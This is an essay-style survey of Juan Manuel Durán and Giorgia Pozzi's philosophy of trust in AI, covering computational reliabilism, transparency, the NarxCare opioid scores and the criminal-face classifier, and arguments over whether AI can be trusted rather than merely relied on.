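# Juan Manuel Durán and Giorgia Pozzi on trust and trustworthy AI

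## The question and the two-part definition of trust

Juan Manuel Durán and Giorgia Pozzi are philosophers at Delft University of Technology who write about artificial intelligence, mostly its use by physicians and scientists. One of their questions is whether people can trust an AI system as they trust a friend, or only rely on it as they rely on a car. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), a survey article for *Philosophy and Technology*, they analyse trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" and ask whether an AI system can meet each part.

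Durán and Pozzi came to the subject from different backgrounds. Durán studied computer science and philosophy in Córdoba, Argentina, worked on neural networks and remote sensing at the national space agency, and then took a doctorate in Stuttgart, according to his profile page at 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities. TU Delft lists him as the 2019 winner of the Herbert A. Simon Award, a prize for early-career scholars in computing and philosophy. His early work was on computer simulation. Simulations are opaque, meaning that nobody can survey or understand all the steps by which the program reaches its result, yet people have to decide whether to believe it. Durán's answer is computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable algorithmic system justifies belief in its output even if its workings stay hidden.

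Pozzi studies the injustice done to patients when physicians discount what they say. She received her doctorate from Delft in April 2024, with Durán as one of her two supervisors. Her thesis, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (Pozzi 2024), starts from what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, for instance by disbelieving a woman because she is a woman. The second chapter is an earlier version of the 2025 article and prepares for an argument about patients and physicians.

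Much of the article surveys other philosophers' views, but Durán and Pozzi take sides on some points. They favour computational reliabilism over transparency, which would justify belief in an output by revealing how the algorithm produced it. They want researchers to resolve questions about reliability before anyone turns to moral trust. They find the sceptics' arguments against trust in AI convincing and every reply incomplete, but they don't conclude that trust in AI is impossible.

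### The physician and the extra factor

The definition starts from an everyday case. A patient can reasonably expect the right diagnosis and prescription from his physician because she went to medical school, knows medicine, and can apply it to his case. This expectation is reliance, which people also have towards a bus that always comes on time. A patient who trusts his physician also expects her to act in his interest and avoid harming him. This second expectation is normative because it concerns what she ought to do, not just what she will probably do, and her medical training does not guarantee that she will meet it. The extra factor is whatever must be present for such a normative expectation to make sense.

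Trust in this sense applies when the trustor hands over a task he cannot fully control, and so makes himself vulnerable to the trustee. It is also specific to particular tasks. A patient may trust his physician to write a prescription but neither trust nor distrust her to repair his car. Distrust would be a moral criticism, which she does not deserve merely because she is not a mechanic.

Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is, and Durán and Pozzi report four accounts of it:

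- Karen Jones takes it to be the expectation that the thought of someone counting on her will move the trustee directly and favourably.
- Russell Hardin ties the trustor's expectations to an assessment of the trustee's motives.
- Carolyn McLeod locates it in the trustor's reasons for relying on the trustee to be willing to do the task.
- Katherine Hawley replaces motives with commitment: the trustee must have undertaken to do the thing.

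An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates why Hawley drops goodwill. Someone regularly brings too much lunch to work, and a colleague comes to rely on the leftovers. If there are none one day, the colleague goes hungry, but nobody has broken a commitment to him.

Durán and Pozzi call the extra factor an "ambivalent" concept and treat responsibility, commitment and goodwill as forms of it, without choosing among these accounts. This is reasonable for a survey, but it causes a problem later. A machine that lacks goodwill might still, on some theory, be subject to a commitment that someone has made, so the conclusion about AI may depend on which account one has in mind.

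The usual way to tell trust from reliance in practice is to look at what happens when things go wrong. McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes this test from Annette Baier, who wrote in 1986 that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". A friend who gives away a secret has betrayed the person who told her, and he may fairly demand an explanation or an apology. A car that will not start has betrayed nobody, and it would make no sense for its owner to demand an apology from it. If he says he trusted the car, he is speaking figuratively.

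The test is less precise than it looks. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most of the literature for ignoring Baier's middle term, being let down. Durán and Pozzi say that a patient may feel betrayed by a misdiagnosis, just as someone may when a friend breaks a secret. Yet a careful physician who gets a hard case wrong has surely, at most, let her patient down. A diagnostic AI also fails by giving wrong answers, so its failures are much more like the misdiagnosis than the broken secret. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) disagrees more radically, rejecting the idea that trust is a form of reliance at all. It treats trust as a belief about what would happen if the trustor relied on the trustee. Durán and Pozzi keep to the standard view that trust is a form of reliance, which they take from Hawley.

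### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness consists of the properties of the trustee that give others good reason to trust her. McLeod's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists competence and willingness as the clear conditions for trustworthiness and treats it as disputed whether the trustee must also have the right motive.

Trust and trustworthiness can each occur without the other. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification, until a British court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her, because they did not know she was unqualified. The opposite happens when a speaker is honest and competent, and so deserves trust, but a listener disbelieves her out of prejudice about her sex, race or class.

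One loose point in the article is its use of the word "reliance". Durán and Pozzi introduce it as a property of whoever or whatever is trustworthy. In their table of definitions, it is an attitude of humans towards AI systems. Later they deny that it is a property that systems have or lack, because it comes in degrees, though many properties do too. The argument needs two terms, because a system can be reliable even when nobody has the evidence to rely on it. Reliability is a system's tendency to give correct or scientifically valid outputs over an appropriate range of cases. Reliance is the attitude of a person who expects something to perform as it should, and with AI it amounts to being justified in believing that the outputs are scientifically valid.

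The slip appears earlier in the version in Pozzi's thesis, where a system that detects cancerous moles with an accuracy near 95 per cent is "more trustworthy" than one near 35 per cent. The published article says "more reliable" instead, which is what the example supports.

The article is also imprecise when it says that trust and trustworthiness are so closely connected that "the presence of one entails the other". Taken literally, this contradicts the article's own example of Alemi, whose patients trusted her although she did not deserve it. The article's next sentence suggests a weaker claim, that one can trust or mistrust only the kind of thing that can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. This claim allows for both trust without trustworthiness and trustworthiness without trust. It also implies that if an AI system is like a lamp, which is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, then calling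 it untrustworthy is as much a mistake as calling it trustworthy.

### AI as recipient of trust and as go-between

AI can enter a relation of trust in two places. It can be the trustee, as when a judge considers whether to act on a program's output. Durán and Pozzi illustrate this with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. They accept that one may call the network reliable, but deny that anyone can trust its outputs. They argue that a judge who sent people to prison for the curve of their nose would violate due process, and that the network is not responsible for its outputs. The first objection would apply equally to a human expert who judged character from faces, so only the second concerns the extra factor.

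AI can also affect whether one person trusts another. Pozzi argues in her thesis that the debate over trusting AI directly has overshadowed this more pressing issue. Durán and Pozzi give it little more than a footnote in their joint article, citing a bank that doubts a loan applicant because of a program's prediction and NarxCare, the case Pozzi has studied most closely.

NarxCare, a system used in the United States, scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi 2023) begins with a woman named Kathryn, whom a hospital discharged in July 2020 while her health was still precarious. Staff told her that she probably did not realise how high some of the risk scores in her chart were. Pharmacies also turned her away. She knew that she had never misused drugs, but her word could not outweigh the score. Her physician could not check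 the score either, because the company that owns NarxCare does not disclose which indirect indicators go into it or how much each one counts.

Pozzi's explanation starts with how physicians judge a patient's report when they have little other evidence. If a patient reports pain and the X-ray shows a broken bone, the physician hardly needs to ask whether the patient is honest. But chronic pain often has no visible signs, so the patient's report may be the main evidence. The physician then looks for signs that the patient is believable, which Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was one such marker. Pozzi argues that the risk score has become another in American pain medicine. Physicians have reason to defer to the score because it seems objective and because those whom the authorities label as overprescribers face legal action. Yet the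 score is based on correlations across a population, for instance among people who consult a certain number of physicians, and such correlations are poor evidence that a particular patient is lying.

This case is like that of the honest speaker, except that the physician might not be prejudiced herself. Pozzi accepts that a physician may act on valid reasons for doubting a patient. The injustice lies in doubting the patient on bad grounds.

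Pozzi cites a study by Gillian Leichtling and colleagues in which clinicians reported that when a new patient had a worrying profile, they declined to prescribe unless the condition was acute and verifiable. This is direct evidence about prescribing but only indirect evidence that the clinicians stopped believing the patient, though that inference is plausible. The pressure on physicians varies by state. Pozzi counts thirteen states that oblige health workers to consult the monitoring records, while in others physicians look only when a case seems suspicious. She grants that using the scores may not yet be the predominant practice.

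In *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, Pozzi and Durán (2024) say that most writers on medical AI reason only from limits on what people can know about a system to ethical problems. For example, if a system is opaque, consent to its use may not be properly informed. Pozzi and Durán call this the informativeness account. They think the influence also runs the other way, so that ethical features of the situation in which a physician uses a system help determine what its output entitles her to believe.

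Pozzi and Durán imagine a system that classifies a patient's mole as melanoma and recommends chemotherapy, with a good explanation. They stipulate that the diagnosis is reliable and that the physician is in no position to overrule the system. Chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which would be treated with a blood transfusion, but this patient's values forbid transfusions. The physician may still believe that chemotherapy is the best treatment biologically, but she may no longer believe that it is the best treatment for this patient. Pozzi and Durán conclude that the system should accept the patient's refusal as input and produce a new recommendation, perhaps surgery. A system that cannot do this will give the same advice every time, treating the patient as a mere source of data and leaving no room for what she has to say. They call this wrong "epistemic objectification", a term they take from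 Fricker.

Pozzi and Durán reject the suggestion that the physician should simply ignore the recommendation, because leaving the melanoma untreated also harms the patient, and a physician whom a system has pushed aside may have no alternative ready. They cite the opioid scores as evidence that systems do push physicians aside. A harder objection is that "best for this patient" was always a value judgement, so values naturally bear on it, while the physician's belief about the tumour has not changed. Pozzi and Durán rely here on a broad notion of health that includes moral and social matters. Someone who prefers a narrower notion can say that the refusal changes what the physician should do but not her medical beliefs. If Pozzi and Durán are right, though, the two halves of their later definition are less separate than they look, because a patient's values would already help determine when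 a physician may rely on a system.

In their 2025 article, Durán and Pozzi consider only one person trusting one trustee with one task. They leave out generalised trust, meaning trust in people at large, and do not examine how a trustor's prior beliefs affect her trust. Early on they suggest that extending the analysis to collectives and institutions such as the World Health Organization should not be overly hard. By the end they are more cautious and leave AI's effects on trust at the collective and institutional levels to further research. The NarxCare case suggests that this caution is right. State mandates, a company's secrecy and the threat of legal action all affect whether Kathryn's physician believes her, and an analysis limited to one trustor and one trustee cannot account for them.

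## Reliance without opening the black box

The obvious remedy for a secret risk score like Kathryn's is disclosure, which fits the view that Durán and Pozzi call transparency.

Disclosure alone achieves little with a deep neural network, because nobody can follow the values of all its variables from one step to the next. Researchers therefore build tools that extract something simpler. One such tool, Quantitative Input Influence, measures how much each input contributes to an output. Durán and Pozzi describe its use in the case of a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom a program had classified as having a low income. He had $14,000 in capital gains, and the program puts only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 in that class. The tool's bar graph attributes the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, though one might have suspected his country of origin.

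*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) states the view in general terms. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path.

### Two objections to transparency

Durán and Pozzi object that transparency leads to a regress. The bar graph is itself the output of a program, which might be biased or leave something out, and a bank could pick a tool whose reports favour the bank. Checking the tool would take a second tool, which would need a third to check it, and so on. They see two ways to stop the regress. The first is to continue until we reach a tool simple enough for people to inspect in full, which they think would make the whole enterprise useless in practice. The second is to accept some tool on faith.

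A third way is to change the man's marital status in the input and see whether the classification changes as the bar graph implies. If the tool passes many such tests, people have good reason to believe its reports because of its record rather than its inner workings. So the regress shows that transparency depends on the kind of evidence its rival uses, which is a weaker conclusion than Durán and Pozzi want. The regress also does not apply to models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees. Durán and Pozzi mention these "transparent solutions" but set them aside.

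Their other objection is stronger. A person can see how a result arose and still have no reason to think it right. Suppose a program classifies a mole as melanoma because it is asymmetrical and more than 6 millimetres across. A physician who learns this still does not know whether these are good grounds for the diagnosis. To judge that, she needs medical knowledge that she will not find by inspecting the program. Similarly, someone who reads the bar graph still does not know whether the man's income really is low.

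### Computational reliabilism from 2018 to 2026

Durán's alternative began with computer simulations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which says that a process is opaque to a person if she does not know every element of it that matters for justification. By that standard most simulations are opaque to everyone, and if justification required surveying every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results.

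Durán and Formanek drop the requirement, drawing on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup today from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's will be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Likewise, a researcher is justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation even if she cannot follow how the simulation produced it.

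To find out whether it is reliable, she looks at evidence from outside the computation. Durán and Formanek list four sources: verification and validation (checking the program against its mathematical model and the results against the world), robustness analysis, a history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other represented populations linked by travel. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak agreed closely, but their predictions of how many people it would affect differed by 5 to 10 per cent. Because the simulations were built differently, their agreement on timing is unlikely to be an accident of either design.

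In the 2026 chapter, Durán extends the view to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an output "if and only if" a reliable algorithmic system generated it, and a reliable system is one whose outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time. He adds that reliability is a propensity and not just a good track record. The 2018 definition had only "if". The stronger wording rules out justification by transparency, since someone who had checked every step of a correct calculation by hand would still lack justification if the program usually failed. Durán calls the definition provisional, and his argument needs only the "if".

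Durán has replaced the four sources with three types of reliability indicator, which he illustrates with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers for promising drugs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team led by Peter Richardson used it to look for existing drugs that might help, and it picked out baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis.

- **Technical performance** covers how people collect the data and how they code, test and maintain the system. BenevolentAI uses best-first search, a method with a long record of success at finding paths through large networks of data.
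- **Scientific practice** covers the theories, concepts and expertise that go into the system. BenevolentAI links diseases, genes and drugs in a "knowledge graph". The graph shows that baricitinib inhibits AAK1, a protein that helps the virus enter cells, and also JAK1 and JAK2, which carry inflammatory signals.
- **Social scrutiny** covers debate, replication and testing by the relevant communities. Ennio Favalli and colleagues warned that blocking the JAK proteins could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as herpes zoster. Richardson's team accepted that some patients should not take the drug, and further laboratory tests supported its use for others.

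Durán compares BenevolentAI with an imaginary twin that finds the same sort of drug by correlation alone. He calls such systems "just a bunch of data analysis". He thinks researchers should believe the twin's proposal only after fitting it into what they know about the disease and running clinical trials.

The example fits Durán's view less neatly than he suggests. He treats the knowledge graph as an indicator of scientific practice, but earlier in the same chapter he uses it as his example of transparency, because it lets people see why the system proposed baricitinib. The social scrutiny was mostly of the drug. Trials of baricitinib give people reason to believe in the drug regardless of what proposed it, and one good proposal is weak evidence of a system's general reliability. Durán partly concedes this when he says of the imaginary twin that the reliability shifts to the human who reinterprets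 the output.

### From believing an output to acting on it

Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma applied the view to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argued that a physician can be justified in believing the results of a medical AI that nobody can see into, if the indicators show it to be reliable. They held that she needs this justified belief before she may act on the results, but that she must also deliberate about what would be good for the patient.

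A pneumonia study that Durán cites in the 2026 chapter shows why good grounds for believing a prediction may not justify acting on it. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model rated patients with asthma as being at low risk from pneumonia. The prediction was statistically accurate, but physicians treat these patients differently from others. A physician who sent them home because of the low score might take away the care that had kept their risk low.

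In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) connect belief and action a little more closely. They hold that a system's reliability gives people a reason to consider its outputs when deciding what to do, though other factors can defeat this reason. This is compatible with the 2021 position and with the case of the patient whose values forbid blood transfusions, where the physician weighs the recommendation of chemotherapy and then rejects it.

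### The classifier of "criminal" faces

The figures for Wu and Zhang's face classifier, Durán and Pozzi's example of a system that is reliable but unfit for trust, need correcting. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) report using 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, 730 of them convicted or wanted and 1,126 not. Their best network classified 89.51 per cent correctly, while someone who called every man in the set a non-criminal would be right 61 per cent of the time. The figure of about 95 per cent, which Durán and Pozzi give and Durán repeats in 2026, comes from the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which was 0.954, not from the share of correct classifications. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal.

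Wu and Zhang themselves calculate that a man whom the network flags would probably not be a criminal. They assume a crime rate of 0.36 per cent. Out of 100,000 men, 360 would be criminals, and the network would flag 89 per cent of them, or about 320. It would also flag 7 per cent of the other 99,640, or about 6,975 men. Only 4.39 per cent of those flagged would be criminals. Wu and Zhang say that they strongly oppose any practical use of the method.

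They also retrained their classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and the average accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about as good as tossing a coin. This is decent evidence that the original result was not mere overfitting, but it cannot show what the network had picked up on. (Durán adds that the accuracy survived a change of architecture. Wu and Zhang report no such test: they retrained an existing network, AlexNet, and kept its architecture.)

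Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that the criminals' photographs came from police and ministry sources and the others from the internet, so any difference between the two sources would match the labels exactly. Wu and Zhang had tried to remove the traces of different cameras, and their network still reached about 77 per cent after they added visible noise to the pictures, but noise does not change how people pose. Wu and Zhang report that organisations such as law firms and estate agents took most of the non-criminals' pictures for their websites, and that their students thought the typical non-criminal faces looked more relaxed. Wu and Zhang did not control for such faint differences of expression, or for social class.

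Durán has since changed his verdict. Later in the same year as his article with Pozzi, he wrote in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) that it is difficult to sustain the claim that the network is reliable. In the 2026 chapter he says outright that the network is unreliable by the standards of computational reliabilism. His reason is that it has only technical performance in its favour. Wu and Zhang built no theory of crime into it, and their categories have no connection with research on why people commit crimes.

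The new verdict is probably right, but this reason for it is doubtful. If a network really could pick out convicted men from new photographs, it would tend to give correct outputs, however little criminology had gone into it. Without the indicators we lack evidence that the network is reliable, but their absence doesn't show that it is unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues give a better reason, which is that the accuracy may well depend on where the pictures came from. If so, it would disappear once all the pictures came from one source.

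The case then no longer supports Durán and Pozzi's claim that trust needs more than reliance. If the network is unreliable, that alone explains why a judge should not trust it, without the extra factor. Their broader argument does not fail with this case, since it also rests on the examples of the friend and the physician. But a fairer test would use an AI system that does well on all three types of indicator, such as a good melanoma detector. To make their point with AI, they would need to show that such a system still lacks something trust requires.

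### How often, and how badly, a system may fail

Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that produces outputs of scientific value "more often than not". Taken literally, this would include an algorithm that succeeds 51 times in 100, which is far too low for medicine. Even a very high success rate can be useless. If one person in 100 has a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but misses everyone who has it.

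An accuracy rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Suppose two systems each examine 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have melanoma. One misses ten melanomas and makes no other mistakes, while the other's only mistakes are sending ten healthy people for needless biopsies. Both are right 99 per cent of the time. If missing a melanoma is a hundred times as bad as a needless biopsy, the first system does a hundred times as much harm.

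Ferrario and colleagues address this with an indicator of scientific practice: whether a system's balance between missed cases and false alarms meets the standards of its field. The system that misses melanomas would then score worse. This is a sensible solution, but it makes reliability depend partly on how bad people judge each error to be, so it is harder for Durán and Pozzi to settle reliability before turning to moral questions, as they plan to.

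Humphreys presses a related point. In a 2020 talk he argued that a single grave error can be enough to withdraw the judgement that an algorithm is reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán illustrates the problem with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4. On the new rocket it tried to convert a number that was too large for the 16 bits available. Durán accepts that such errors are a serious challenge and replies with four conditions, depending on what went wrong:

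- If the error may be random, one should run the algorithm again under similar conditions. Should the error not recur, it was bad luck and the algorithm keeps its standing.
- If the circumstances have changed, as when a face-recognition system meets people in surgical masks, one should suspend the judgement of reliability until the old circumstances return or someone adapts the system.
- If people were relying on the wrong indicator, they should replace it as soon as a better one is available.
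- If an indicator was missing, the relevant community should debate the output and may override the earlier assessment.

The advice about masks is good. We do not call a person's eyesight unreliable because she cannot see in fog. Applied strictly, Humphreys's standard would disqualify most physicians, and Durán is also right that it threatens every way of justifying belief in algorithms.

Yet the conditions mostly tell people what to do after a disaster. A reviewer pointed out to Durán that nobody could have rerun the Ariane launch, and he answered that the case belongs under wrong indicators. That may be so, but the better indicator would have had to be in use before the launch. His treatment of NarxCare is even weaker. The system had wrongly flagged Kathryn because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers, and Durán suggests that cross-checking her medical history would let people continue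 to regard the system as reliable. The cross-check would show that the score was wrong, which might help Kathryn but would not make the score more reliable. Outsiders can also hardly debate the merits of a formula that the company keeps secret. Durán himself doubts that his conditions cover every case.

### Whether the indicators can bear the weight

Durán and Pozzi themselves raise another difficulty, the "tyranny of the few". Researchers rarely have all the relevant indicators for a system, so the few they have influence the verdict too much. Wu and Zhang's network is a good example, and perhaps an embarrassing one, because Durán and Pozzi judged it by its accuracy alone, which made it look reliable. More indicators would help, but Durán admits in 2026 that he has no full account of how to weigh them or what to do when they conflict. Two hospitals could disagree about the same system on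 the same evidence, and computational reliabilism has no method for settling the disagreement.

Durán and Formanek call a simulation reliable when it yields "trustworthy results" most of the time. If reliability is part of what makes something trustworthy, this definition is circular. Replacing "trustworthy" with "true" or "accurate", as Durán's later definitions do, easily fixes this. The circularity could return only if "scientifically valid" means no more than that scientists have accepted the output. Acceptance by scientists is already one of the indicators, so in that case it could not be independent evidence of validity. In medicine, a biopsy or the later course of the disease usually provides an outside check.

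The regress is harder to escape. Goldman's reliabilism avoids it because it doesn't require anyone to show that a reliable process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists must give reasons to believe that the process is reliable, so they require the indicators to be reliable too. For example, a simulation that depends on random starting positions can be no more reliable than its random-number generator. In a footnote, they ask where this chain ends and say they cannot answer. Durán's 2025 defence adds that a better indicator must not be open to defeat by another. He hopes this will help to stop the regress, but it only stipulates that the regress ends.

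It seems unfair to hold a regress against transparency alone, since in practice the chains behind transparency and computational reliabilism both end with methods that people have tested against the world. Computational reliabilism does have the advantage that its indicators are largely independent of one another. If a validation study is flawed, the evidence from scientific debate may still stand, whereas a chain of explanatory tools fails if any link does.

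### What explanation can add, and what human-AI teams can

Defenders of explanation can reasonably reply that, even if seeing how a result arose does not show that it is right, it can show that the result came about for the wrong reasons. The inventors of LIME, another explanatory tool, described a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background. Anyone who knows this will stop trusting its classification of a husky in the snow, however well it did on earlier pictures.

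Explanation can also support a belief when people combine it with other knowledge. A physician who learns that a program relied on a mole's asymmetry, and who knows that asymmetry is a sign of melanoma, has a reason to accept the diagnosis. Durán allows for something like this in a footnote on "contextual transparency", which combines knowledge of how the algorithm works with knowledge of the real-world patterns it tracks. By contrast, information about how Wu and Zhang had collected their photographs discredited the criminal-faces network without anyone having to look inside it. Explanation is therefore best treated as one more indicator, often valuable and sometimes dispensable. Ferrario and colleagues take nearly the same view in their reply to a critique by Ramón Alvarado, where they treat access to a system's internal properties as one contributor, often optional, to the case for its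 reliability.

They also propose a new indicator, "complementarity". A physician and the AI system she uses form a team, which shows complementarity if it makes smaller errors than either would alone. For example, the physician might get 12 cases in 100 wrong, the system 10, and the two together 7. A record of complementarity gives a patient some reason to believe the team's next diagnosis, even if he knows nothing about the system. Complementarity is not necessary for reliability, because no team can beat a perfect system, and it is not sufficient, because a bad physician and a bad system may do better together and still do badly. Averages can also hide a group of patients for whom the team does worse.

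Ferrario and colleagues themselves report a finding that is awkward for the proposal. A review of more than 100 studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that in prediction tasks, which would include diagnosis, teams of a human and an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A hospital therefore has to measure the team's reliability, because it cannot assume that adding a physician to a good system, or a system to a good physician, makes the diagnosis more reliable.

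## Whether AI can meet the extra requirement of trust

Suppose a melanoma detector does well on every type of reliability indicator, so that a physician may justifiably believe its diagnoses. Sceptics say that she still cannot trust it, however accurate it becomes, because it is the wrong kind of thing to trust. In their view, trusting it is a category mistake, like asking what colour the number seven is. Their argument runs as follows:

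1. One can trust only someone or something that can act out of goodwill or bear a moral obligation.
2. AI systems can do neither.
3. Therefore, nobody can trust an AI system.

The conclusion does not make the detector untrustworthy, and sceptics have no objection to relying on it.

### Three accounts of trust

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan 2020) defends the argument by comparing three accounts of trust. On all three, the trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, believes her competent to do it, and is vulnerable if she does not. These conditions raise no special difficulty for AI. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident of arriving, may correctly believe that the car drives well, and will suffer if it crashes. The accounts disagree about what must motivate the trustee to act.

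On the affective account, the trusted person must act out of goodwill toward the trustor. For example, a friend might keep a secret because she cares about the person who told her and is moved by the thought that he is counting on her. If she keeps it only to stay out of trouble, he can rely on her silence but does not have her goodwill. Ryan accepts that engineers could program a machine to react as though it cared, but the machine would feel nothing, so what happened to the trustor would not matter to it.

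The normative account concerns what the trustee ought to do. She must understand what the trustor expects of her and be free to decide whether to do it. If a friend tells her in confidence that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement, she may tell the police, and his complaint that she broke his trust carries little weight. If she breaks his trust without such an excuse, he may blame her. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet this requirement because it cannot be morally responsible for what it does.

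Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, explains the normative point by contrasting predicting what someone will do with judging what she ought to do, a contrast he credits to Philip Nickel and Krist Vaesen. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday and relies on her to do so again so that he can burgle it. Brendan, who is chronically ill, goes to the physician who has treated him for fifteen years, confident that she will relieve his pain. Jane does Stan no wrong if she stays at home, but Brendan's physician has an obligation to try to help him. When an AI system's wrong diagnosis leads to an avoidable death, people look for someone else to blame, such as the designers, the supervising physician or the hospital.

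This contrast alone does not exclude AI, because "ought" has more than one sense. We can say that a smoke alarm ought to sound when there is smoke without thinking that it has duties. Hatherley needs the further claim that trust involves a moral "ought", so that we can blame those we trust if they fail to do what they ought. He has good support for this claim in medicine, where physicians have duties to the patients in their care.

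He also explains that the question matters in medicine because AI could change whom patients depend on. If AI remains a tool like the stethoscope, patients can go on trusting the physician who interprets its results. But if AI outperforms the physician, she may have to defer to it. Her patient's most important judgements would then depend on something the patient can rely on but not trust.

AI easily meets the rational choice account of trust. On this account, a trustor estimates how likely the trustee is to do what the trustor hopes, and the trustee's motives do not matter. Ryan replies that this is only reliance. He uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, but it seems wrong to say that they trust him. Following Onora O'Neill, Ryan adds that competent people with the same evidence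 should agree about how reliable someone is, but may still differ over whether to trust him. People also make peace with former enemies whose record gives them little reason for confidence.

The employer is a good example because it has nothing to do with machines, so it does not assume what the sceptics want to prove. A defender of the rational choice account could reply that the women should also predict how he would behave if the law changed. That would explain why they are wary of him, but his ill will would then matter only as a sign of what he might do. Russell Hardin also treats trust as a matter of expectations, but he requires the trustee to take the trustor's interests into account because they are the trustor's. Hatherley quotes Hardin as saying he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve his interests. So an expectation-based account of trust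 becomes more plausible when it includes motives, but AI then fails to meet its requirements again.

Durán and Pozzi present the result as a dilemma. If trust requires goodwill or responsibility, we can trust AI only by treating it as more human than it is. If trust requires only a good prediction, we can trust AI, but trust is then no different from reliance.

### Replies that give AI some agency

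One can deny the second premise, that AI systems lack the traits trust requires, by arguing that a modest version of those traits is enough. Starke, Brule and colleagues do this for medical AI in *Intentional machines*. They ascribe minimal agency to AI systems, though they do not think these systems have beliefs or desires. Their example, the Berlin key, comes from the sociologist Bruno Latour. It is a door key that its user cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps to enforce a rule about locking up, Starke and colleagues conclude that it is an agent in a weak sense. If a key can be an agent, they argue, so can an AI system, which also adapts to its surroundings and influences them.

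They say we should ask about a system's reliability, competence and intentions. Here, a system is reliable if it does not malfunction and competent if its predictions are accurate. We have less reason to trust its intentions if it discriminates against some patients, and more if people can easily interpret it.

The analogy does not help them much. Someone who uses a Berlin key relies on it to lock the door, but he hardly trusts it as he trusts a friend. The intention that people should lock up belongs to whoever had the lock installed, and a tenant who dislikes the rule would complain to the landlord. Starke and colleagues also allow for a weaker, indirect sense of trust in AI. The interview study *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms at face value* quotes a passage in which they tie this trust to the intentions of a system's developers and of those who control its quality.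 Such trust is plausible, but it seems to be trust in people.

Chen (2021) ascribes "derived intentionality" to AI systems, partly because they are products of what people intentionally do and partly because they can do things that seem to need intelligence, such as playing chess. Similarly, ink on paper means something because a writer meant something by it. Chen says that engineers should aim for "trust-responsiveness", a disposition to prove reliable when others trust the system. A person may try harder because a friend is counting on her, but a melanoma detector makes the same number of mistakes whether or not the physician trusts it. Calling a system trust-responsive adds little to calling it reliable unless its behaviour depends on the user's trust.

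Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh (2022) judge a system by how it functions and how others perceive and reason about it. They regard refusing to ascribe agency and intentions to AI as unjustified human exceptionalism, and they link a system's ability to betray us to its purpose and to the possibility of deception. *The Elephant in the Room* also argues against human exceptionalism, pointing out that animals can trust us. This is a fair point about who can be a trustor, but the dispute over AI is about who or what can be a trustee. In Ryan's example of an animal as trustee, a man leaves his dog at home alone, as he often does, and it tears up his couch. He is disappointed, but the dog has not betrayed him.

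Durán and Pozzi raise the same objection to all three replies. They ask how minimal "minimal agency" is, and whether a system that has it would be as responsible and accountable as a person. If it would not, it still cannot meet the normative expectations that distinguish trust from reliance. I think this objection succeeds against the replies as they stand. An AI system may well be an agent in the sense that a key is, but the first premise requires the kind of agency that makes goodwill or obligation possible.

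Simion and Kelp's reply does not require AI to have agency. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains, they take trustworthiness to be a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they derive an AI system's obligations from its functions. A melanoma detector has a design function because its makers meant it to find melanomas, and it can acquire a further function through a history of finding them successfully. If it is strongly disposed to fulfil both functions, it is as trustworthy as it can be. Goodwill would strengthen trustworthiness but is not necessary for it.

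This reply holds that AI systems can bear obligations, and it gives a clear sense in which they ought to work. But the smoke alarm ought to work in the same sense, and nobody blames it when it fails. Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on what the extra factor is, which Durán and Pozzi leave open. AI may meet the requirement if the factor is a commitment that a thing can have without being open to blame, but not if it is moral responsibility.

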